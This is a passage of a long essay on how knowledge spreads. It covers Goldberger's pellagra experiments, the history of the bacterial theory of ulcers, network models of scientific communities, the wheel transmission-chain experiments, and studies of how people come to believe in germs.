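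In *Prisoners and Pellagra*, Harkness examines how free the men were to refuse. Goldberger and Brewer seem to have explained the risks fairly. But half the men were murderers serving life sentences, for whom a pardon was a very large reward for risking a disease that can kill. The only sign Harkness found that the organisers worried about this was that Goldberger once put quotation marks around "volunteers" in a letter to his wife.

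One of the lifers, Guy James, wrote to Governor Brewer during the experiment to beg for early release. Brewer refused. When people in James's home town complained that a murderer was getting off lightly, Brewer told them that James had pleaded to go back and serve his life sentence. The letters contain no such request. James was among those who became most clearly ill. The public complaints were mostly about leniency, and Harkness found only one published attack on the experiment as coercive, by an anti-vivisection campaigner.

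### Goldberger tries to infect himself

In the spring of 1916 Goldberger tried to catch pellagra. On 26 April he injected his assistant, George Wheeler, with blood from a patient, and Wheeler did the same to him. They rubbed a patient's nose and throat secretions into their own noses and throats, and swallowed capsules containing scabs from patients' rashes. At other sessions people swallowed patients' urine and faeces mixed with flour. *Distillations* counts eight sessions and 17 volunteers, including Goldberger's wife, Mary, while McCollum, in *The Newer Knowledge of Nutrition*, counts Goldberger and 15 others. Some felt sick, but nobody got pellagra.

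McCollum noticed a gap in this test. The volunteers were presumably well fed, so a weak germ that attacks only malnourished people might have done them no harm. The prison experiment partly fills the gap, because about half of the convicts fell ill after eating badly while kept away from patients. The two experiments suggest that contact with patients is neither necessary nor sufficient for pellagra.

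The germ theory could survive if the germ was everywhere and lay dormant until a poor diet weakened someone. In *Pellagra Forum*, a Mississippi doctor, Lee (1916), made nearly this argument, but blamed silica in the drinking water instead of a germ. According to Lee, Goldberger had "simply starved a lot of convicts" until they could no longer resist the silica. To distinguish this idea from Goldberger's, someone would have had to find the missing nutrient and show that it cured patients who still drank the same water and were exposed to the same germs. The difference hardly mattered in practice, because better food would prevent the disease on either view.

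### Why many doctors still resisted

*Scintillations from the Pellagra Symposium* (1915) reports the objections, some of them sensible, that physicians raised at a meeting in Dallas a week after the prison experiment ended. Stewart Roberts of Atlanta said that good food would help anyone with a wasting disease, whatever the cause. He wanted patients to go three years without symptoms before anyone called them cured, and he expected the cause to be a parasite or a poison. W. L. Allison of Fort Worth had heard of patients whose diet seemed fine. Another speaker, however, thought Goldberger's theory was the only one with much support.

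W. J. MacNeal of the Thompson-McFadden Commission argued that the convicts' rash was not a reliable sign of pellagra. Others disliked that newspapers had reported the results before a medical journal did, and a few accused Goldberger of fraud.

Politics made the dispute worse. Goldberger was a Jewish doctor from New York, and he was telling Southerners that their economy made people sick. Many sharecroppers planted cotton up to their doors, leaving no room for a garden or a cow. Goldberger could not change this, and told a reporter, "I'm only a bum doctor." He later found that a few cents' worth of brewer's yeast could cure the disease, and yeast helped stop an outbreak after the Mississippi flood of 1927. He died in 1929, eight years before a biochemist in Wisconsin identified niacin as the missing substance. Pellagra then faded from the United States as farmers grew more kinds of food,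 more homes got refrigerators, and wartime laws required bakers to add niacin to bread.

### Palmer's thousand stomachs

Doctors made the opposite mistake with stomach ulcers. Researchers had seen spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century. In 1940 two Americans, Freedberg and Barron, found them in 37 per cent of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed. When they presented the work, some doctors in the audience recalled patients whose ulcers had cleared up during treatment for syphilis with metals such as bismuth.

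In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported on more than 1,100 specimens of stomach lining taken from patients and healthy people through a suction tube. He found no spiral bacteria. He concluded that the bacteria others had seen came from the mouth and multiplied only after death or close to an ulcer.

The stain Palmer used is probably why he found no bacteria in 1,140 specimens. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, say that he used a standard dye that shows tissue well, whereas silver shows these bacteria much more clearly. Bad luck cannot explain the result. If just one specimen in a hundred had contained bacteria that he could see, the chance of missing them in all 1,140 would be about one in 100,000. With the wrong stain, examining a thousand specimens gave him little more evidence than examining ten would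 have.

Researchers rarely wrote about bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's study, although many accounts say that his study stopped research on stomach bacteria for decades. The study was large, Palmer was a leading specialist, and his result agreed with the common belief that nothing could live in stomach acid. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145.

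The search covers only English-language papers indexed in one database, so it could have missed some research. Still, four papers in 162 suggests that Palmer confirmed a decision most of his colleagues had already made. Radomski and colleagues give several reasons for that decision. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. Surgeons could heal ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid. Ulcers became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which made stress look important, and some psychologists described an "ulcer personality".

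The acid theory was also partly right, since acid does help to cause ulcers. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* notes that reducing acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent on a placebo. The mistake was to conclude from the treatment's success that acid was the whole cause.

Meanwhile, some patients had been taking an effective drug for the wrong reason. Bismuth was a traditional stomach remedy, and we now know that it kills the bacteria. According to *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), a handbook chapter on the history, American manufacturers left it out of their antacids after 1950 because tests showed that it neutralised very little acid. Like the people who took corn to Europe, they dropped an ingredient without knowing what it really did.

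### Warren and Marshall

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria on a stomach biopsy in 1979. In *Reminiscences on Helicobacter pylori*, he recalls that it was then a "known fact" that bacteria could not grow in the stomach. Colleagues told him to find more cases if he thought it mattered, so he looked at every stomach biopsy that came in. In *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis*, by Warren and Marshall (1983), he described 135 specimens in which he had found the bacteria using a silver stain. Most showed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

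Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, worked with Warren on a study of 100 patients having an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach through a flexible tube. They took samples from areas of the lining that looked undamaged, and kept the results in separate departments until a statistician had received them all. The laboratory at first threw away its cultures after two days, as it did with ordinary throat samples, and nothing grew from the first 34 patients. Colonies first appeared on a plate left in the incubator over the Easter holiday.

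Marshall and Warren found the bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers (just below the stomach) and 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. Four patients had both kinds, so 31 patients had ulcers, and 27 of them had the bacteria, compared with 31 of the other 69. The bacteria were also closely linked to gastritis in patients without ulcers. Palmer thought the bacteria had simply moved into damaged tissue, but in these patients the damage could not have been an ulcer. Marshall and Warren admitted that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect.

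In 1984 Marshall deliberately infected himself by drinking a culture of the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. He developed gastritis but no ulcer. In the 1970s more than half of the volunteers in an American study of stomach acid had also developed gastritis, probably because tubes put into their stomachs accidentally spread the bacteria. More than 15 years later these people were still infected, but few had developed ulcers. Infection causes gastritis, but most infected people never get an ulcer, which is one reason doctors found it hard to believe that the bacteria mattered.

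The best evidence came from treatment. Marshall, Warren and colleagues published a double-blind trial in 1988, in which neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who had received which drugs. Duodenal ulcers came back within a year in 84 per cent of the patients who still had the bacteria and 21 per cent of those who had lost them. The researchers could randomly assign the drugs but not whether a patient lost the bacteria, so the patients who lost them might have differed in other ways.

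Early trials elsewhere were less impressive. *Helicobacter pylori* explains that the available drugs cleared the infection in only about a quarter of patients. At the relapse rates in the 1988 trial, these drugs would have reduced relapses only from 84 to about 68 per cent, a difference that a small study could easily miss. Later trials with better drugs confirmed that clearing the infection cured ulcers. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

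### Can a community share results too quickly?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to illustrate his surprising finding that, in some situations, a group of researchers is more likely to reach the truth if its members see less of each other's work. Zollman (2007) found this using a model from economics. Like Kitcher's chemists, the researchers in the model all choose whatever looks best, but they also learn as they go.

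Suppose that the researchers are doctors choosing between two ulcer treatments. The model then runs like this:

1. Each doctor starts with an estimate of how often each treatment works.
2. Each doctor gives some patients whichever treatment looks better.
3. The doctors count the successes and failures.
4. They update their estimates using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
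5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the group settles on one treatment.

To work through one update, suppose everyone knows that acid treatment succeeds half the time. Antibiotics really succeed 60 per cent of the time, but nobody knows this. A doctor's opinion of antibiotics can be written as *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures. After seeing *s* successes among *n* real patients, the new estimate is

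(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Let *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, so that each doctor starts with an estimate of 60 per cent. Each then tries antibiotics on five patients. One doctor cures two of hers, and her two neighbours cure one and three of theirs. Together, that makes 6 successes in 15 patients, so her estimate falls to (3 + 6) / (5 + 15), or 45 per cent. This is lower than the success rate of acid treatment, so she gives up antibiotics.

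Now put six such doctors in a ring, where each sees the results of the doctors on either side, and compare them with six who all see everything. These are the chances of giving up antibiotics after one round:

| | Patients each doctor sees | A particular doctor gives up | All six give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 30 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Ring | 15 | 9.5% | at most 2.1% |

Each doctor is about equally likely to be wrong in either group. But fully connected doctors all see the same results, so they all give up together. Nobody then tests antibiotics, so the group never discovers its mistake. In the ring, all six give up only if every set of three neighbours has bad results. Two of these sets together include all six doctors, so this requires no more than 12 successes among all 30 patients, which happens about 2.1 per cent of the time. Otherwise at least one doctor carries on, and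 later results may win the others back.

A group connected in a ring learns more slowly, because good results also take longer to travel around it. Zollman found a robust trade-off between a group's reliability and its speed in reaching the right answer. Stubborn researchers can also keep an unpopular idea alive. But in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warns that combining stubbornness with limited communication works worse than either alone, because the group then takes too long to agree.

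*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tests other settings of the model and finds that the benefit of fewer connections often disappears. The benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, the samples are small, or the treatments are almost equally good. If each of the six doctors treats 50 patients instead of five, the chance that the fully connected group gives up after one round falls from 9.7 per cent to about one in 5,000. The ring then offers almost no extra protection, and it is still slower. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing communication is "a robustly poor recommendation" for real scientists. Zollman (2025) now says that there is no simple relationship between the shape of a network and what its members come to believe, and that much depends on the kind of problem.

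The ulcer case is also a poor example of the effect. If Radomski and colleagues are right, hardly anyone was still working on bacteria when Palmer's study appeared, so it could not have drawn many researchers away. Radomski and colleagues doubt that other good examples will be easy to find, because a misleading result usually starts a controversy and some researchers carry on with the unpopular theory.

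Zollman's model also leaves out the kind of error Palmer made. The doctors in the model go wrong through bad luck, which more patients would correct, but Palmer used the wrong stain, which would have hidden the bacteria even in ten thousand specimens. To correct his error, someone had to question the method. Freedberg and Barron had warned about the choice of stain in 1940, and Palmer cited their paper. Šešelja and Straßer therefore conclude, contrary to Zollman, that ulcer researchers shared too little information. That fits the facts better, but Palmer had apparently read the warning and not acted on it, so circulating it more widely would have helped less than reading it critically.

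## The wheel experiments

People have improved their practices both with and without knowing why they worked. Goldberger prevented pellagra years before anyone identified niacin as the missing substance, while Lister used a theory of germs to work out what else to disinfect. But history can't show how much the knowledge helped, because each episode happened only once and we can't observe what Lister would have done without Pasteur's work. Older inventions leave even less evidence, since an arrowhead can last for thousands of years without any record of its maker's ideas about it. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes how researchers try to get around this by creating miniature societies in the laboratory.

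In one early experiment, Caldwell and Millen asked small groups to make paper aeroplanes or build towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and kept replacing old members with new ones. Later participants did better than earlier ones, although everyone had the same amount of time. A transmission chain is a simpler version, in which each participant inherits the previous one's results. To learn whether such progress depends on growing understanding, researchers can test what each participant knows and see whether knowledge rises along the chain as performance does.

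### Four weights on a wheel

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the best-known test of this kind in April 2019. Boyd had helped develop the "cultural niche" hypothesis, which predicts that technology can improve without much understanding, whereas Pinker's "cognitive niche" gives individual reasoning a larger role. The researchers recruited students in Lille, France, and gave them a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could be moved to 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴, or 20,736, configurations.

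Each participant went through these steps:

1. They saw the last two wheels that the previous person had tried, with their speeds. The first person in a chain saw nothing.
2. They chose positions for the weights on a computer. An experimenter set up the real wheel and released it, and the screen showed its speed.
3. After five tries, they looked at ten pairs of wheels. For each pair they said which wheel would be faster, or that there would be no difference.
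4. They left their last two wheels to the next person.

There were 14 chains of five people, and participants earned more if their own wheels and the next person's were fast.

One of the two variables that determine the wheel's speed is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to set spinning. A weight of mass *m* at a distance *d* from the axle adds *md*² to the moment of inertia. The positions ran from 6.5 to about 37 centimetres from the axle, so a weight at the far end of a spoke added about 33 times as much as the same weight at the near end. A wheel with all its weights close to the axle therefore speeds up more easily.

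The position of the centre of mass matters too. If the top and right-hand weights are farther out than the other two, the wheel starts with extra weight high up and on its downhill side, which helps it accelerate. But moving those weights out also raises the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two effects. In a later computer version, the best setting put the top weight in position 5, the right-hand one in position 3 and the others in position 1, next to the axle.

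Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* gives the average speeds, which work out at these times for one metre:

| | First person | Fifth person | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 | about 154 |
| Time in seconds | 29 | 25 | 23 |
| Understanding score | 4.60 | 4.47 | 10 |

Each chain tried at most 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels, yet the fifth participants had closed more than 70 per cent of the gap between the first participants' wheels and the best possible one. The fifth participants understood the wheel no better than the first. Participants did know something about it, because they scored higher than the 3.3 or so expected from guessing. Derex was therefore exaggerating when he told Scientific American that "They had no clue about why it works".

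The data can't rule out a small improvement. The plausible range for the change in understanding included gains of up to 0.25 points per generation, which would add up to one more correct answer by the end of a chain.

### Passing on a theory

The Lille researchers ran another 14 chains in which each participant also wrote a short theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before, even though someone who learned from a theory that inertia matters could have used their five tries to investigate something else. Understanding seemed to rise a little faster in these chains, but it started lower, and the last participants understood only slightly more than those who had inherited no theory.

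Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, six received one that covered both, and 18 received one that covered neither.

People who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than people without a theory on questions about inertia, and worse on questions about the centre of mass. People who had read about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because the theory affected which wheels they tried, since a person who builds only balanced wheels never sees what an unbalanced one does. Among the participants who inherited no theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding.

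This comparison is partly confounded, because anyone who inherited a theory about inertia also inherited two wheel configurations from the person who believed it. In a later experiment with the same wheel, Derex and others found that inherited ideas, accurate or not, narrowed people's search.

The narrowing did not slow the wheels down, because knowing more about one variable made up for knowing less about the other. In a problem with twenty variables, knowing more about one would hardly make up for ignoring nineteen. The Board of Health's study of the 1854 cholera epidemic may be a historical example. Its investigators, who had inherited a suspicion of bad air, measured the air in detail, but the parish inquiry was the one that compared people who drank from the Broad Street pump with people who didn't.

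### Tinkering with some idea of what works

Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution, admired the experiment but told Scientific American that it did not contradict the cognitive niche hypothesis. Imperfect understanding is not the same as none, he said, and "Learners do not tinker at random". The students had avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. The data support Morin, since most of the participants' wheels were either balanced or heavier at the upper right, as the fast wheels are. CNRS's press release about the study, *It is not necessary to understand a technology in order to improve*, nevertheless calls the wheels "more or less random".

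The experiment also does not rule out that understanding contributed to the improvement. If understanding stayed at about 4.5 out of 10 all along the chain, growing understanding did not cause the improvement, but each person may still have relied on the modest understanding they had. To measure how much this understanding contributed, someone would have to run chains in which it could not help.

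Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, did this with 900 people online. In one condition, participants adjusted a simulation of the wheel and watched it roll. In another, they moved four sliders and saw only how much money each setting earned, up to 40 pence. The sliders secretly followed the physics of the wheel, so a participant could learn, for example, that moving one slider inwards usually paid more. In the third condition, the researchers scrambled the payments, so each setting still had a fixed value but there was no pattern to learn. Each condition had 30 chains of five people, and the researchers ran the experiment twice.

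Earnings rose even with scrambled payments, which random trials and copying can explain. In the first experiment, a random setting paid nothing about two times in three. Someone who tries five settings at random has about an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one that pays, and can pass it on by repeating it at the end. The next person can reuse it and risk trying for a better one.

These are the average gains, in pence per trial:

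| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation, scrambled sliders | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Gain per generation, sliders with a pattern | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Gain per generation, visible wheel | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| Advantage of sliders with a pattern over scrambled sliders | 10.95 | 3.86 |

The large advantage in the first experiment was partly an accident, because people like symmetrical settings and often began with one. A balanced wheel always rolls, so with the pattern in place these settings earned 22.6 pence on average, compared with 8.44 for the rest. Participants could do well at once without reasoning about causes. In the second experiment, the researchers made the right-hand weight twice as heavy and paid people for the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. Symmetry no longer helped, and the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

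A pattern gave people an early advantage, but that advantage did not clearly grow over the generations. In the second experiment, most of it came from the first three generations. The best slow wheels are very similar to wheels that don't move, so people who follow a rough idea of what slows a wheel down soon end up with one that gets stuck. Saral and colleagues conclude that rough causal models help most at the beginning, when there is a lot left to improve.

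They call causal reasoning beneficial but dispensable. Chains improved without it, but "dispensable" understates how useful it was. In the second experiment, four generations of copying with scrambled payments added about 3.9 pence, and having a pattern to exploit added about as much. A society that could not reason about causes might eventually reach the same tools, but it would start well behind.

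People who saw the wheel earned no more than those who had only the sliders. Their first guesses were better, with the weight on the correct side, but they then tried such a wide range of settings that they lost this advantage. It is also hard to tell how much people reasoned in the slider condition. Heyes points out in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that "technical reasoning", meaning reasoning about physical objects, is hard to distinguish from learning by association and from other kinds of reasoning. Someone who notices that a slider pays better when it is farther in, and keeps moving it that way, may not be thinking about causes at all.

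### Does understanding rise with speed?

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the Lille test had failed to detect an improvement in understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak explains that "no difference" was always a wrong answer. Participants might have assumed that each of the three possible answers was right about equally often. If so, they would have chosen "no difference" for about three of the ten pairs and lost those points however well they understood the wheel.

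This would have lowered scores in every generation, so it can't by itself explain why they stayed flat. But it would also have narrowed the range between pure guessing and perfect understanding to about 3.3 to 6.7, making a small rise harder to detect. The "no difference" option was still useful, because a student who fully understood inertia but thought the centre of mass was irrelevant would have chosen it for half of the questions. Without it, that student would have had to guess and would have got some of them right by luck.

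The Lyon team built a copy of the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. A follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, found the same when participants inherited only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Their wheels also became more alike over the generations. The researchers took this as a sign that people used reasoning to fill in the missing parts. But people who only keep whatever rolls fastest will also end up with similar wheels, because few designs are close to the best.

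In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report a third version, which they ran in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They used the ten Lille pairs without the "no difference" option and graded each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. The grades rose by about 0.39 points per generation over the first four generations. People with better theories tended to have faster wheels, but scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to theory grades or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

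Every participant in the Gothenburg experiment except the first in each chain received a theory from the person before them, so a later participant could have written a better one by copying it and adding a phrase. That would be weak evidence of individual insight, but explanations might improve collectively in a similar way. The theories got worse again in the fifth generation. Those participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote, and Högberg and colleagues think this reduced their motivation.

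None of this shows that understanding made the wheels faster, since someone who inherits a fast wheel can gain that understanding by looking at it. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, considers it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or is only enhanced by it.

### One person with more time

The wheel experiments don't show that a chain does better than one person who has as many tries as the whole chain. When Derex, Edmiston and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, people who worked alone in repeated sessions, for the same total time, outperformed those in every other condition. This makes sense because one person remembers what they have tried, while each new member of a chain has to start by learning what the last one did.

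In real life, though, nobody has five lifetimes. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, object that Osiurak's side neglects the time and energy it would take to acquire skills without learning from others. A midwife who needs 46 years of births to detect a small benefit from washing faces this limit however well she reasons. Derex and Boyd had also run an earlier experiment in which people built virtual totem poles, which required making tools to make other tools. Boyd told Scientific American that the more complicated the task was, the more people with social information outperformed people without it.

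### Hadza bow makers

The participants in Lille and Gothenburg were mostly European university students, who may not be typical. Heyes notes that children in Vanuatu copy the pointless steps in a procedure more faithfully than American children do. The participants also had about half an hour with an unfamiliar device. Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied experts with a tool they had used all their lives, the bow of the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Over 95 per cent of Hadza men own one. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to draw or the string sat farther from the bow.

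The men made powerful, versatile bows but only partly understood how design changes would affect them. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. This fits the cultural niche hypothesis and resembles the case of the cooks who treated corn with alkali without being able to say why.

Hadza boys start making bows as young as three, so a fifteen-year-old may already have twelve years' experience and have learned most of what practice can teach. This may help explain the lack of any improvement with age. A bow maker might also feel that a bow is wrong and correct it by hand, yet struggle to answer a question about one variable at a time. Most importantly, the interviews are about people who inherited a good design, and whoever first improved the bow may have understood it better or worse than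 those who copy it now. Harris does not think that the two hypotheses exclude each other, and the study found that some features of the bow were more closely linked to causal knowledge than others.

### Wheels and infections

A participant in Lille knew how well a wheel worked within about half a minute. The same wheel would do nearly the same next time, and participants could adjust only its four weights, which the researchers had made sure would affect the result. With an infection, the result comes days later and depends partly on luck, and nobody supplies a list of things to try. Semmelweis had to come up with the idea that doctors' hands might matter.

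Copying whatever works also becomes much less reliable. Suppose a student midwife watches five births with each of two methods, and 10 per cent of mothers die with one method and 3 per cent with the other. About 55 per cent of the time, she will see the same number of deaths with both. If she tosses a coin in those cases and otherwise copies the method with fewer deaths, she will choose the better one about 64 per cent of the time. A chain of such midwives could still improve, but far more slowly than people who can nearly always tell which of two wheels is faster. The wheel experiments therefore probably exaggerate how well hygiene can improve by trial and copying alone.

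Explaining a tool is also different from improving it. Anyone can see that one wheel is faster than another and keep it without knowing why it is faster. The explanation becomes useful when circumstances change. Suppose the Lille researchers had added a sixth person to each chain and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll. The two fast wheels this person inherited would have been little help, but someone who understood inertia would have moved the weights outwards at once. Officials in 1830 had a similar problem when they inherited cordons that had worked against plague and tried them against cholera.

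*Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* reports an experiment on how changing conditions affect what people pass on. Chains of participants passed advice about a fishing game from one generation to the next. When conditions stayed the same, they mostly passed on which bait to use. When conditions changed, the advice shifted towards which fish to aim for, so that later players could find the right bait themselves. But only the chains in stable conditions got better at the game, partly because people in the changing conditions kept recommending bait that no longer worked.

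Written theories did not make the Lille wheels faster, but this is also weak evidence about scientific explanations. Participants had 340 characters to explain their thinking. They were paid more for fast wheels, so they would lose money by building a slow one to find out what a particular weight did. They couldn't question the person before them, and nobody checked what they wrote. Pasteur had years to work on his explanation, room to publish it at length, and an opponent who carried flasks of boiled hay into the Pyrenees to try to prove him wrong.

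## How people come to believe in germs today

Children learn about germs without repeating Pasteur's or Koch's experiments, and most believe in microbes long before they see one, if they ever do. Lane and Shafto (2017) cite studies in which children of three and a half often explained an illness by contact with germs, and children of four or five often predicted that someone who came into contact with germs would get sick. The prediction takes some reasoning, because the child has to apply a general rule to a new case, but a child could hardly have worked out the rule alone.

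### Germs and the Tooth Fairy

The psychologist Paul Harris and colleagues studied this kind of belief in *Germs and angels* (2006). In three experiments, they asked children aged four to eight whether five kinds of thing exist:

| Kind of thing | Examples | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Things anyone can see | Cats, trees | Exists |
| Invisible things known to science | Germs, oxygen | Exists |
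| Beings that adults tell children are real | Santa Claus, the Tooth Fairy | Exists |
| Beings that adults don't vouch for | Monsters, witches | Does not exist |
| Impossible things | Flying pigs | Does not exist |

The children were more confident about germs and oxygen than about Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy. *Imagination and Testimony in the Child's Construction of Reality* (Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2007) describes four further experiments in which children were again confident of both kinds of invisible thing.

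When the researchers asked for reasons, children seldom said that somebody had told them. They mostly talked about what the thing does, for example that germs make you ill, and adults give similar reasons. But a child with a cold has observed only the cold, and learned from somebody else that germs exist and that they caused it. If an effect were enough to show that its supposed cause exists, finding a coin under the pillow would be better evidence for the Tooth Fairy than having a cold is for germs.

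In the Harvard Gazette's *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!* (2004), Harris says children have "quite good antennae" for consensus among the people around them. Adults mention germs in passing, as when they tell a child to wash because there are germs on the toilet seat. They rarely say that they believe in germs. People do say that they believe in God, and saying so implies that others don't. *Beliefs about Unobservable Scientific and Religious Entities* reports on 25 American parents and their five- to seven-year-olds, who were asked about things such as germs and angels. Both parents and children were more confident that the scientific ones exist. But with so few pairs, it is hard to tell whether the children learned this from their parents' wording or from everyone else they knew.

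### Feeling that you understand

Someone can be sure that germs cause disease without being able to say how. Most people know that cholera causes diarrhoea, but few could explain that the bacteria release a toxin that makes the gut lining pour out salt and water. People often don't notice such gaps until they try to explain something.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this with everyday devices in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

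1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

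People's first ratings of how well they understood the devices averaged around the middle of the scale, according to Cook's interview *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings fell after people tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the result can't be due only to a difficult test making people more modest, whatever the subject. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

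People may make this mistake because they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know which button to press. Similarly, many people probably know when to wash to avoid germs, which is a useful causal model, but very little about the mechanism.

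Another possible reason is that people count what others know as partly their own. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this by describing invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not. Participants then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) gives these averages for three of the four experiments:

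| Experiment | Participants | Scientists understand it | Scientists don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 2.42 | 1.79 |
| Second | 106 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| Fourth | 257 | 2.10 | 1.90 |

People felt they understood the glowing rock slightly better if scientists understood it, even though they had learned nothing about how it glowed. The effect is small, and was only a thirtieth of the scale in the fourth experiment, where the researchers reminded people that a description is not an explanation. In the third experiment, with 244 people, the same effect appeared whether the researchers called the phenomenon simple or complicated. This makes it less likely that people were just embarrassed to admit ignorance of something easy.

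In the second experiment, some participants heard that scientists understood the phenomenon but that the government kept the explanation secret. Their average was 1.77. The abstract of Sloman and Rabb's *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* says that the effect does not occur when the explanation is secret. That slightly overstates the result, because 1.77 is about halfway between the other two averages and the sample was only 106 people, but access may still matter. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people also feel they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

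In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan repeated the test in China and got the result they had predicted. Sloman took part in both studies, so a replication by a separate team would be more convincing. None of these experiments covered germs, which should be a good test case because everyone knows that doctors understand them.

Keil (2010) says in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists too may have coarse explanations with many gaps, and that science succeeds because they learn to draw on what other people understand. The 99 physicists in Hardwig's example fit this description.

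### A microscope in rural Punjab

Most adults in rich countries grew up among people who took germs for granted. In *Learning, Hygiene and Traditional Medicine*, Bennett, Naqvi and Schmidt (2018) studied women mostly without that background. The women lived in villages in southern Punjab, Pakistan, and had joined adult literacy classes. Only about one in ten had been to school. Many people there follow Unani medicine, which descends from the ancient Greek theory of humours. According to Unani medicine, diarrhoea comes from overeating and too much "heat", a quality of certain foods unrelated to their temperature.

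The researchers randomly divided 210 classes, with 4,032 women, into three groups. The first group had a 90-minute session with a microscope. The women made slides of standing water, buffalo dung and spoiled food from nearby, and took turns looking at them while the others watched on a screen. Several days later they had a 90-minute lesson on how to avoid infection. The second group had only the lesson, and the third had neither.

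Asking people whether they wash is not much use. Before the trial, 96 per cent of the women said that they washed their hands after defecating, but only 29 per cent had a place for handwashing. So surveyors scored each woman's appearance from 1 (extensive visible dirt) to 3 (none). They also asked which of three complaints she and her young children had had in the past two weeks: diarrhoea, fever and cough. These are the improvements compared with the third group:

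| | Microscope and lesson | Lesson only |
|---|---|---|
| Women's hygiene score, after 3 months | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Women's hygiene score, after 16 months | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Complaints avoided per woman, after 3 months | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Complaints avoided per woman, after 16 months | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Complaints avoided per child, after 3 months | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Complaints avoided per child, after 16 months | 0.05 | 0.08 |

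The microscope group became cleaner and stayed cleaner for over a year, and the women reported fewer illnesses. The figures for children are too uncertain to show any benefit. The lesson alone did almost nothing for the women's appearance, but after 16 months surveyors found soap in more homes in both groups, by 10 percentage points in the microscope group and 12 in the lesson-only group.

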